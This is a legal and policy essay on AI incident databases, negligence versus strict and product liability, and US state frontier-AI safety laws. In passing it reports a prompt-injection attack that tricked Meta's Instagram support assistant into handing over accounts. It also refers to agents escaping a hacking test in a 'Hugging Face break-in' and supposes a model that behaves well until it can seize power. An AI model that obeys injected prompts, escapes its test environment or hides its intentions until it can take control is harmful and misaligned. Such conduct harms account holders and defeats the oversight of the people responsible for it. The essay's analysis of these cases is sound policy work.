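The labels would be of little use if coders disagreed about the same incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of agreement in which two people with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents independently and then settled their differences. The team compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers.

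The two people agreed only modestly on the severity of the harm, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed more, at 0.56, on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Four of the eight models initially scored below zero on that question. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classifications in the study. But the team had refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones.

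The eight models did best on the MIT scheme's questions about cause, intent and timing, where all of them comfortably exceeded the human level of agreement. That agreement doesn't make the labels informative about care, because the reviewers had to ignore anything they knew about an incident beyond the database's reports. If no report mentions a skipped test, two people and eight models can all label the harm unintentional, but their labels won't show whether the company was careless.

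The low score on severity reflects disagreement among experts about how bad the harm was, even though news reports usually describe it. Experts would probably disagree more about whether a company had taken reasonable care, because the reports seldom describe the events they would need to judge.

Coders agree much more on plain facts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) measured agreement on what happened after an incident. On the same kind of scale, agreement was 0.97 on whether anyone had investigated the incident, 0.95 on financial remedies such as compensation, and 0.82 on whether the response involved denial or defensiveness. Database designers are therefore likely to get more consistent answers by asking coders whether a warning existed and who received it than by asking whether somebody was negligent.

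### What companies had told their investors

Companies' own filings provide some evidence about foreseeability. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents to see whether the companies involved had disclosed the type of risk involved in each incident, both in the filings in force when it began and in the next filing.

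| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In 852 cases, or 44.8%, the company had named the type of risk before the harm began. This is some evidence that the harm was foreseeable, and occasionally strong evidence. For example, Tesla told investors that it expected its vehicles to be in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury", so it could hardly argue in court that nobody had foreseen a fatal crash.

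Most companies write more vaguely. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" would cover almost anything an AI system could do wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted both incidents and warnings into the 24 types of harm in the MIT repository, then checked a sample of 94 matches. One coder judged that the company had described the harm for the same kind of system in 46 of them, 26 of them Tesla's. The coder judged five matches to be wrong. In the other 43, the company had mentioned the harm only for its AI in general or for another system. A court that required a fairly specific description of the harm would give those 43 warnings little weight.

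The timing suggests that many warnings were a reaction to general excitement about AI rather than to a particular danger that a company's engineers had found. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. Boilerplate warnings still matter legally, because the test is what a reasonable company would have anticipated. If a company's competitors all warn their investors about a danger, it will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

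Even a specific warning doesn't prove negligence, which also requires that the company failed to take a precaution it should have taken. Filings seldom show what a company tested or what a safeguard would have cost. A company that has studied its hazards carefully may well list more of them than one that has never looked, so treating disclosure as a sign of negligence would penalise the more careful company for its candour.

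The absence of a risk from a company's annual reports is even weaker evidence of whether the company could have foreseen it. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI. A warehouse operator could surely foresee that a machine handling cans might pierce one, but the accident was tiny in relation to Amazon's business, and disclosure rules concern what matters to investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72.

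The same rules help explain why companies disclosed almost none of the harms that fall on society as a whole. Of the 169 incidents involving disinformation, damage to the information environment or concentration of power, 98% belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. These harms were foreseeable, since people have warned about AI disinformation for years. But no particular person can sue over them, so investors have less reason to worry.

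A warning that a company writes after the harm has begun is not evidence of foresight, so Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm started where the records allowed it. That date was typically about four months before the one in the database. If they had used the database date throughout, companies would have appeared to disclose the risk in advance in another 106 incidents.

OpenAI doesn't appear in these figures because the study covers only companies that file with the commission. OpenAI was involved in more of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected than any registered company except Alphabet.

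### Causes and replies

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) comes closer to recording carelessness, because its coders looked for causes inside organisations. They read AIAAIC reports on 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. An incident could have more than one cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% |
| Human, such as abuse of a tool or too much trust in it | 69 | 34% |
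| Technical | 25 | 12% |
| Developers' choice of harmful functions | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |

In another 15 cases the reports gave no cause.

Several of the organisational causes are missing precautions. They include weak password rules at chatbot companies that stored intimate conversations, incomplete data protection assessments, and security weakened by a rushed launch. Four incidents involved a lack of fail-safe measures. In one of them, a retailer did too little to prevent false accusations of theft based on its facial recognition system.

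The 58% figure covers more than negligence, because the organisational group also includes companies that deliberately sold their users' data, which is worse, and companies whose policies were merely vague. The coders did not ask what a reasonable organisation would have done or what that would have cost. The figure also depends on which incidents were sampled. Privacy law often requires companies to ask for consent, and users can see when they weren't asked. Skipped tests are hidden from outsiders, so a sample of crashes or power failures would probably show fewer organisational causes even if the companies had been just as careless.

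Companies could fill the gap by explaining what went wrong, and since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to record such explanations. Among 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged as responses, covering 48 incidents. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the rest recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

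Those answers often blamed somebody else. When a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust the program themselves. Even in official statements, companies promised to learn from the event without explaining what they had learned. Microsoft did this in its blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release.

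Richards and colleagues found signs that incidents were less likely to draw a response when it was clear whom to ask. The developer and the deployer were the same known organisation in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither was known, mostly deepfakes, were over-represented among those with a response, because the lack of anyone to hold responsible provoked parents and politicians to act.

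Aviation, which inspired the database, has specialist investigators who can establish the details themselves. Richards and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the Uber crash. He could do this because transport investigators had published their findings.

### A form for recording care

A database could record care without ruling on negligence by asking four factual questions about each incident:

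1. Hazard: did the organisation know, before the harm, that this system could fail in this way?
2. Precaution: which step would have prevented or reduced the harm, and was it available at the time?
3. Cost: how much money, delay or lost usefulness would that step have involved?
4. Decision: who chose to go ahead without it?

Each answer needs its own evidence. The coding instructions for *Whose Risks Count?* sensibly require a coder to support every label with an exact quotation or enter "unknown". "Unknown" must be separate from "no", or poorly reported incidents will look like blameless accidents. The coder should also note whether the evidence dates from before or after the harm, to guard against hindsight, and whether it is a document, an official finding, an allegation or the coder's own inference. Allegations need particular care because every negligence lawsuit contains them. If several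 organisations were involved, each should have its own form.

The form has no box for "negligent". A court or a researcher can use the answers to decide whether conduct was negligent, and coders are more likely to agree on the answers than on whether there was negligence.

An incident in *Whose Risks Count?* shows how much of the form a well-reported case would fill. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had introduced to help users recover their accounts. With basic text prompts, they persuaded the assistant to link existing accounts to new email addresses that they controlled. Their victims included the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora. Some accounts ended up for sale, and others displayed pro-Iranian messages. The records and articles that the study quotes support these entries:

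| Question | Entry for Meta | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Known in general terms; what the assistant's developers knew is unknown | Annual report of January 29, 2026, which warns of "prompt injection", the use of text to trick a model |
| Precaution | Perhaps an identity check that the assistant could not bypass | Coder's inference only |
| Cost | Unknown | None |
| Decision | Meta built and deployed the assistant; the people who approved it are unknown | Meta's announcement and news reports |

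The annual report came out eleven weeks before the attack, so it is fair evidence that Meta knew about this kind of danger. In its next quarterly report, on April 30, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" in a statement about the risks from its AI projects. That change came after the attack began and didn't mention it, so a coder can't use it as evidence of what Meta knew beforehand.

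Because of the blanks, no one can tell which version of the blackout this case resembles. The prompts were simple, which makes it less likely that Meta tested the assistant thoroughly and missed an unusual trick. But a coder would need the company's internal records to tell whether Meta forgot a test or ignored a warning.

The accident report on the Uber crash would fill far more of the form, including what the company knew about its drivers' phone use and which safeguards it had neglected or withdrawn. Only the cost would be an estimate. The agency that investigated the crash could demand documents, whereas the coders of the Instagram case had only news articles and public filings.

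### Who gets into the databases, and what they miss

A count of completed forms would still not show how common negligence is, because journalists prefer surprising stories about famous companies and most of the reports are in English. A few volunteers with particular interests can also shift the totals. Richards and colleagues suspect this happened with police technology, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so many harms go unreported that the databases still give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for wrongful arrests, which people can count, but not for negligence as long as nobody records it.

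The databases include companies that carelessly skipped a test and caused harm, but not companies that skipped the same test and were lucky, or that ran it and fixed the fault. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how much difference the test makes. Evidence about care also comes largely from lawsuits, leaks and official investigations, which tend to start where people already suspect wrongdoing. Careless companies are therefore probably more common among well-documented incidents than among incidents in general.

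Drawing conclusions about catastrophes is even harder. The largest group of incidents in the MIT tracker is malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and the manipulation of individuals. These cases involve different organisations and precautions than a regional blackout would, and much smaller losses. Hoffmann found that harm so far has been only weakly related to a system's capability, since simple algorithms have hurt many people. This is a good reason to regulate simple algorithms, but it provides little evidence about dangers that only very capable systems could pose, because few such systems existed when most of these incidents took place.

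Small incidents can matter to a later case about a large one because they give others notice of the risk. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. The first police force to make that mistake might have argued that it trusted a new tool in good faith. Detroit's police changed their rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Any force that now arrests somebody on a facial match alone will find it hard to argue that a wrongful arrest was unforeseeable. Similarly, after the Hugging Face break-in, the next AI developer whose agents escape from a test can't claim that such an escape was unheard of.

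## How negligence compares with strict and product liability for catastrophic harm

Negligence is only one of the rules that could determine who pays for an AI disaster. The main alternatives are strict liability, under which a developer pays no matter how careful it was, and product liability, which depends on whether the company sold a defective product.

In the power-network example, the company would have to pay damages under negligence law if it skipped the test (version B) or ignored the result (version C), but not if no test would have found the fault (version A). Under strict liability, it would have to pay in all three versions.

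Product liability probably wouldn't apply, because the company built the agent for its own use and never sold it. If it had sold the agent to a network operator, a court would have to decide whether software counts as a product, which American courts have not settled. The court would then look for a defect, and the tests for one include risk-utility and consumer expectations. Under the risk-utility test, which is close to negligence, the court weighs a design's benefits against its risks, given what a safer design would have cost. Under the consumer-expectations test, it considers whether the product was as safe as its users expected. An agent that switches off a network's safety limits would fail the second test even in version A, but it might pass the risk-utility test if nobody knew how to build a safer one.

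### Care and activity

In the earlier calculation, a $5 million test halved a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $500 billion blackout, cutting the expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. Suppose also that the company would earn $15 million from the agent before paying for the test or any damages, that it can pay damages in full, and that a court would hold it negligent for any blackout if it had skipped the test.

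| The company's choice | Its expected gain under negligence | Its expected gain under strict liability | Expected gain for the company and victims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and release | −$35 million | −$35 million | −$35 million |
| Run the test and release | $10 million | −$15 million | −$15 million |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the company runs the test and releases the agent. The test is all the care the Hand formula requires, so the victims bear the remaining expected loss of $25 million, which is more than the company gains. Under strict liability, the company would bear that loss itself, so it doesn't release the agent.

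In the standard economic account, negligence and strict liability can both make people take care, but only strict liability gives them the right incentive to limit how much of a dangerous activity they do. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians however well he drives, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to build or release a model at all. That decision matters most when no available test or safeguard would make the model safe enough.

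Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law fails when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court has no missing precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had argued in its defence in court that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

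He is right that the law allows the argument, but a drug too harmful for anyone is an easier case than the agent in the table, which is marginal. To call the agent's release negligent, a court would have to know that the tested agent still had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a blackout, and then weigh that risk against the agent's benefits. Judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether a company should have made a product at all. Strict liability leaves the comparison to the company, which usually knows more about the agent than a court does and loses its own money if it gets it wrong.

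### Benefits the developer doesn't collect

The table leaves out the agent's benefits to people who don't pay the company. Suppose the agent prevents minor power cuts that would have cost local businesses $20 million. With that benefit included, testing and releasing the agent makes society $5 million better off overall. But under strict liability the company still expects to lose $15 million, so it doesn't release the agent.

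Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a company bear all the costs of an activity when the company may collect only part of the benefits. He thinks this problem is especially serious for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because they benefit so many people in so many ways. Strict liability would also affect which requests models refuse. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever somebody used information about medicine doses to harm themselves would make its model refuse questions about doses far more often than is good for patients.

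Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. A $20 million subsidy would solve the problem in the example, but in practice nobody would know the right amount. Ramakrishnan also points out that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from suppressing a particular useful answer that might lead to a lawsuit.

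His objection is convincing for medical advice but much less so for a model's ability to design a new pathogen, which could do enormous harm and has few everyday uses.

### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

The rule Ramakrishnan finds easiest to attack is strict liability for all AI harms, which *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against. The serious proposals for strict liability are narrower. Weil and others rely on an old doctrine about abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of neighbours who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. They have to pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions, because these activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people are careful. Weil puts frontier AI, the most capable models, in the same group.

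Henson (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. AI developers have admitted that they don't know what their technology can do, for good or ill. She thinks strict liability suits such a technology because an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

The idea has spread beyond law journals. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone develop a bioweapon. After the Hugging Face break-in, Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued that this doctrine already provides an answer to who should pay when models cause harm.

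Ramakrishnan objects that courts have usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also excludes activities in common use, and he expects dangerous AI capabilities to become common. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, or only in simple code, would. He thinks the answer should depend on how much risk each capability creates and how good the reasons are for releasing it, and that a negligence court would ask those questions openly.

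A legislature could set the old doctrine aside, and drawing lines is less of a problem for a bill that applies only after a catastrophe. Training a frontier model also isn't a common activity yet, since few companies can afford the computing power. But some arguments for strict liability support negligence just as well. If a company admits it doesn't know what its model can do and releases it anyway, that helps a plaintiff prove negligence. The Future of Life Institute says that we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. If they don't take it, they are already negligent, and the remedy is to make negligence easier to prove. Strict liability is really needed when the company was careful, as in version A.

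### Harm from a product nobody sold

Product liability might look like a compromise, since it is sometimes strict and sometimes close to negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks it leaves too much out. It applies only when a company sells or otherwise distributes a product commercially, so it would not cover:

- a model that thieves steal from the developer's servers;
- a private copy that the developer gives to an outside tester, who turns out to be unreliable;
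- a model that the developer uses only inside the company;
- a model that the developer gives away without any commercial motive.

The break-in at Hugging Face is also outside product liability, because OpenAI was running the models in its own tests. Negligence covers all of these cases.

Ramakrishnan also thinks product liability directs a jury's attention to the wrong thing. California's standard instruction on the risk-utility test asks jurors to consider the cost and disadvantages of "an alternative design". But developers discover most of a model's behaviour through training rather than designing it. The mistake in version B was skipping a test, and asking whether a different design would have been better addresses that only indirectly. Catherine Sharkey, a leading defender of product liability for AI, has replied that lawyers can cite a developer's choices about training data and testing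 as evidence that the product was defective. That helps in version B, but not if the model was sound and the failure was that staff didn't watch how customers were using it.

Product liability also tends to favour the customer over everybody else. In a 1998 case about a bomb made from fertiliser, a federal appeals court threw out a claim against the manufacturer partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. That test doesn't consider what bystanders would expect. An AI model that helps a terrorist may also be doing exactly what its user expects.

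Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for the most blatant malfunctions, as long as it supplements negligence instead of replacing it.

### Two reforms to negligence law

Negligence also has gaps, because it protects people mainly against injury and property damage, and only in narrow circumstances against purely financial loss or emotional distress. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that talks to a child in a sexual way and leaves the child severely distressed. Under current rules, the developer would probably owe neither victim a duty of care. Ramakrishnan compares the sales agent to a stock trader's escaped parrot. The trader isn't liable to a stranger who buys shares because of something the parrot said and loses money.

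His first reform would widen the duty so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He argues that developers have a closer connection to the harm than most people who carelessly make a fraud possible, because they made these agents and have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. A 2023 case gives him some support. New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that he might do it. The court allowed the claim even though the victims' loss was purely financial.

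The wider duty would change less in the blackout case than one might expect, even for businesses that lost only money. An agent that disabled the safety limits because it misread its sensors hasn't done anything that would clearly be a crime if a person did it. The duty would help more if the agent had sabotaged the network on purpose.

The second reform concerns proof. A jury can sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan would apply this inference to an AI model that has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The victim's family could get their case to a jury by proving what the chatbot did, without separate evidence that the developer had breached its duty. Under a stronger form of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

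This could help poorer claimants a great deal. Few people outside the AI companies can explain to a jury how a developer should have tested its model, and many of those who can used to work for the companies or depend on them for access to their models. In version B, the families could start with the fact that the agent disabled the safety limits, and the company would have to explain why it had skipped the test.

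But the rule also covers version A. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes a related problem in product liability, which is that developers write safety goals such as "do not crash" into their systems, so every crash departs from what they intended and counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have avoided it. He calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Ramakrishnan considers a definition of malfunction that could be criticised in the same way, behaviour contrary to the developer's specific intentions. Ramakrishnan's rule is milder because a developer can still win by showing that it was careful. However, jurors would know that two hundred people had died, and hindsight could make them more willing to find fault, as it did the students in the drawbridge experiment, so a malfunction rule could come close to strict liability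 even though nobody had chosen that.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that would go further. The bill would make a developer pay for injuries to people who weren't using its model if the model's behaviour would count as negligent or intentional in a human. Ramakrishnan thinks it is a mistake to judge the model's care instead of the developer's. Suppose a developer gives a model a bad database, and the model therefore tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe. The model may have acted reasonably on the information it had, even though the developer was careless.

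### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Few companies could pay $500 billion in damages. A company can't lose more than it has, so once the damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster makes no financial difference to it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion but is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer might as well choose the second, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the first, because a jury might decide that it had been careful and so didn't owe the damages that would bankrupt it.

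The invented numbers for the blackout show how much this matters. If the company can pay only up to the value of its assets, and cares only about its expected profit, it will behave as follows:

| The company's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $50 billion | Skips the test and releases | Skips the test and releases |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Runs the test and releases | Skips the test and releases |
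| $100 billion to $200 billion | Runs the test and releases | Runs the test and releases |
| More than $200 billion | Runs the test and releases | Doesn't release |

Strict liability works best only for the very richest companies. Negligence works better for those with between $50 billion and $100 billion, as Ramakrishnan says. Neither rule makes a $5 million test worthwhile for smaller companies, although the test prevents $25 million of expected harm.

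The advantage of negligence in the second row depends on how courts treat causation. A company that runs the test owes nothing, while one that skips it pays for every blackout, including those the test would have missed. If courts made a company that skipped the test pay only for blackouts the test would have prevented, it would face half as many claims and would need $100 billion of assets before the test was worth running, just as under strict liability.

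Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a nearly bankrupt company more dangerous. A developer that has caused a disaster and expects to lose everything in court may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He suggests, among other measures, that legislatures make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company did not use a safety precaution that a comparable developer did. The skipped test in version B is almost exactly such a case. Directors can't pay $500 billion either, but the risk of losing their own homes would give them a reason to be careful.

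Another remedy is compulsory insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes it for companies that train and deploy advanced AI. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he said that the amount of cover should rise with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Henson suggests umbrella insurance along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Insurance makes more money available to victims, although some disasters are too big for any insurer to cover. An insurer could also check whether a company had run the test and charge it less if it had.

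### Punitive damages for small warnings

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current law: it requires proof of negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. Weil's most original proposal addresses the part of the risk that nobody can insure by also awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a much larger risk, even if the company's conduct was not outrageous.

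Suppose the power company has only $10 billion. If the agent causes a regional blackout, the victims will never recover the other $490 billion. Suppose also that the same fault causes local power cuts, which do $1 million of damage each and happen 200 times as often as regional blackouts. A court could add one two-hundredth of $490 billion, or $2.45 billion, to the damages for each local power cut, which the company can afford. The expected extra payments for local power cuts would then equal the expected damages the company couldn't pay for regional blackouts. If the company were also strictly liable, it would face almost the same choices as in the first table, so it would no longer want to skip the test, or to release the agent at all.

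The court can set the right amount only if it knows the ratio. If local power cuts are actually 2,000 times as common, the right addition is $245 million, and the company has paid ten times what it should. Nobody has reliable figures for this ratio for the worst AI disasters. Punitive damages of $2.45 billion would also be 2,450 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional, so American courts probably couldn't adopt the scheme in full.

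A company might also prevent the local power cuts but leave the bigger danger in place. It would then avoid the punitive damages, and everybody else would lose the warning that the power cuts would have given. Weil would therefore limit these damages according to whether the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. He concedes that liability can deter a large disaster only if smaller, more likely incidents are connected with it.

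### Criminals, spies and missing evidence

Many of the worst scenarios involve a third party, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon. The terrorist probably can't compensate anyone, so the victims will turn to the developer.

Strict liability for every kind of misuse would be absurd. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice becomes a capable hacker and empties someone's crypto wallet. No court would make the developer pay just for teaching him. It is harder to decide what to do about capabilities that have few innocent uses, or that help defenders as much as attackers. He expects it will sometimes be right to release a model that finds security flaws, even though criminals will use it too, because it will help more people repair their systems.

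Negligence law already allows claims against those who carelessly let criminals cause harm. In 2008, Florida's highest court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer that stores a dangerous model on a badly protected server is in a similar position. If the developer had excellent security and a foreign intelligence service still defeated it, the victims would get nothing under negligence. Strict liability could still make the developer pay, which may be hard on the developer, but the victims did even less to cause the harm.

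Causation is hard to prove under both rules, but only a negligence claim requires proof that the developer's carelessness made a difference. Weil argues that this is very hard to prove because AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace how more testing would have changed the result.

Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when a defendant has clearly been careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered full damages. In a 1998 case, the judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may conclude that the negligence caused it. These decisions make Weil's objection less serious,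 although a company can't be sure how lenient a judge will be.

Neither negligence nor strict liability helps if the victims can't tell which model the attackers used. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps records of what customers do with it. It has no such records once it has published the model for anyone to download, so the riskier kind of release may also be harder to sue over. A jury can at least hold the choice of release against the developer under negligence, while under strict liability that choice doesn't matter unless someone can first connect the model to the attack.

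### Disasters that leave no working court

A lawsuit needs a surviving victim, a court and a defendant that must obey the court. Human extinction or an AI takeover of the government would leave none of these. The prospect of paying damages therefore wouldn't deter a developer that expected such an outcome, though it would have other good reasons to avoid it. Replacing negligence with strict liability or adding insurance wouldn't change this.

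Weil's punitive damages could still work, because courts would award them before the disaster. But at $10 million a life, as before, a minor incident with a one in a million chance of having ended in extinction would justify $80 billion in punitive damages. That would bankrupt most companies on the basis of a probability that nobody can measure. Courts might also have no minor incident to award damages for, if a model behaved well until it could seize power.

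Ramakrishnan and Weil both accept that liability has limits, but they disagree about how central it should be. In an article for Lawfare, Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung gave tort law an important but subsidiary role and said that, if forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation. Weil replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that it might be too early for detailed regulation, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought that they were emerging and that governments urgently needed powers to act before any harm occurred. One reason is that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. The need for such powers is hard to deny for disasters that no court would survive.

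### What depends on naming negligence

Courts would reach almost all of these results whether or not AI safety researchers had a category called negligence. They would decide the three versions of the blackout the same way even if every report called it an accident. A judge can find that releasing a model was careless, award punitive damages for recklessness or hold a developer responsible for poor security without consulting a risk taxonomy. Judges would have to accept Ramakrishnan's two reforms, and judges or legislators would have to accept strict liability for frontier AI. Adding negligence to a taxonomy wouldn't enable an insolvent company to pay damages or show which model a criminal had used.

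A taxonomy could affect the choice between the rules. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities depends on how much danger remains when people are careful, and nobody can work that out from a category that mixes version A with version B. If most serious AI failures resembled version B, the best response might be to make negligence easier to prove. If most resembled version A, the case for strict liability, or for not building some systems at all, would be much stronger. Legislators would learn which kind is more common only if the people who record AI failures distinguished blameless accidents from negligent ones.

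## Statutes, safety frameworks and audits as measures of care

Juries and inquiries usually decide after a disaster what a careful company would have done, but a legislature can decide beforehand by writing a rule. Suppose a statute required every AI agent to pass the standard test before a company put it in charge of a power network. In version B of the blackout, where engineers skipped that test, the victims' families would only have to show that the company broke the rule and that this led to the deaths. They would not have to argue about what the test cost or how much it reduced the risk.

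### Breaking the rule and obeying it

American lawyers call this doctrine negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 New York case, a car hit a buggy after dark and killed its driver, who was travelling without the lights that state law required. The trial judge let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered. The state's highest court ruled that leaving them off without an excuse was negligence in itself, and that jurors had no power to relax the rule.

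The doctrine applies only if the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v Scott*, an 1874 English case, a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals, so the sheep's owner lost his case.

Courts also excuse some violations of statutes. In a 1939 New York case, a car hit a brother and sister who were walking along a highway with their backs to the traffic, although a statute required pedestrians to face it. The court excused them because traffic was much heavier on the other side, so obeying would have been more dangerous. An AI developer that skipped a required test might similarly argue that running it would have been more dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test of hacking skills.

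The three states with laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models differ in how they treat the breach of a safety statute in a negligence case. In New York, a breach without an excuse is negligence. In California, courts presume negligence, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, a breach is evidence of negligence, which a jury may find sufficient.

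Obeying a statute usually isn't a full defence. Legislators set minimum standards and can't anticipate every danger, so a court may decide that a careful company would have done more, just as it may when a company has followed industry custom. Compliance is still good evidence of care, especially when a regulator has examined the particular danger. But the company in version B couldn't excuse skipping a test that every careful developer ran by pointing out that no statute required it.

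### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws are very similar. They impose their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard, because these developers operate in all three states.

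| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
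| Private suits over violations | Only the attorney general can seek penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation | The law creates no right to sue | The law creates no right to sue |

The main duty in all three is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. But a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly more demanding, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic. Neither law names a test that a model must pass or a level of risk that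 is too high.

Most of the other duties don't define adequate care either:

| Duty | Who decides what is good enough? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company, as long as it covers the ten topics |
| Follow the framework | The company, because it wrote the promises |
| Publish a report with each new model | The legislature sets the contents, but a company can comply by publishing alarming results |
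| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The legislature, but the duty concerns honesty rather than safety |
| Report critical safety incidents | The legislature, but the duty begins only after something has gone wrong |
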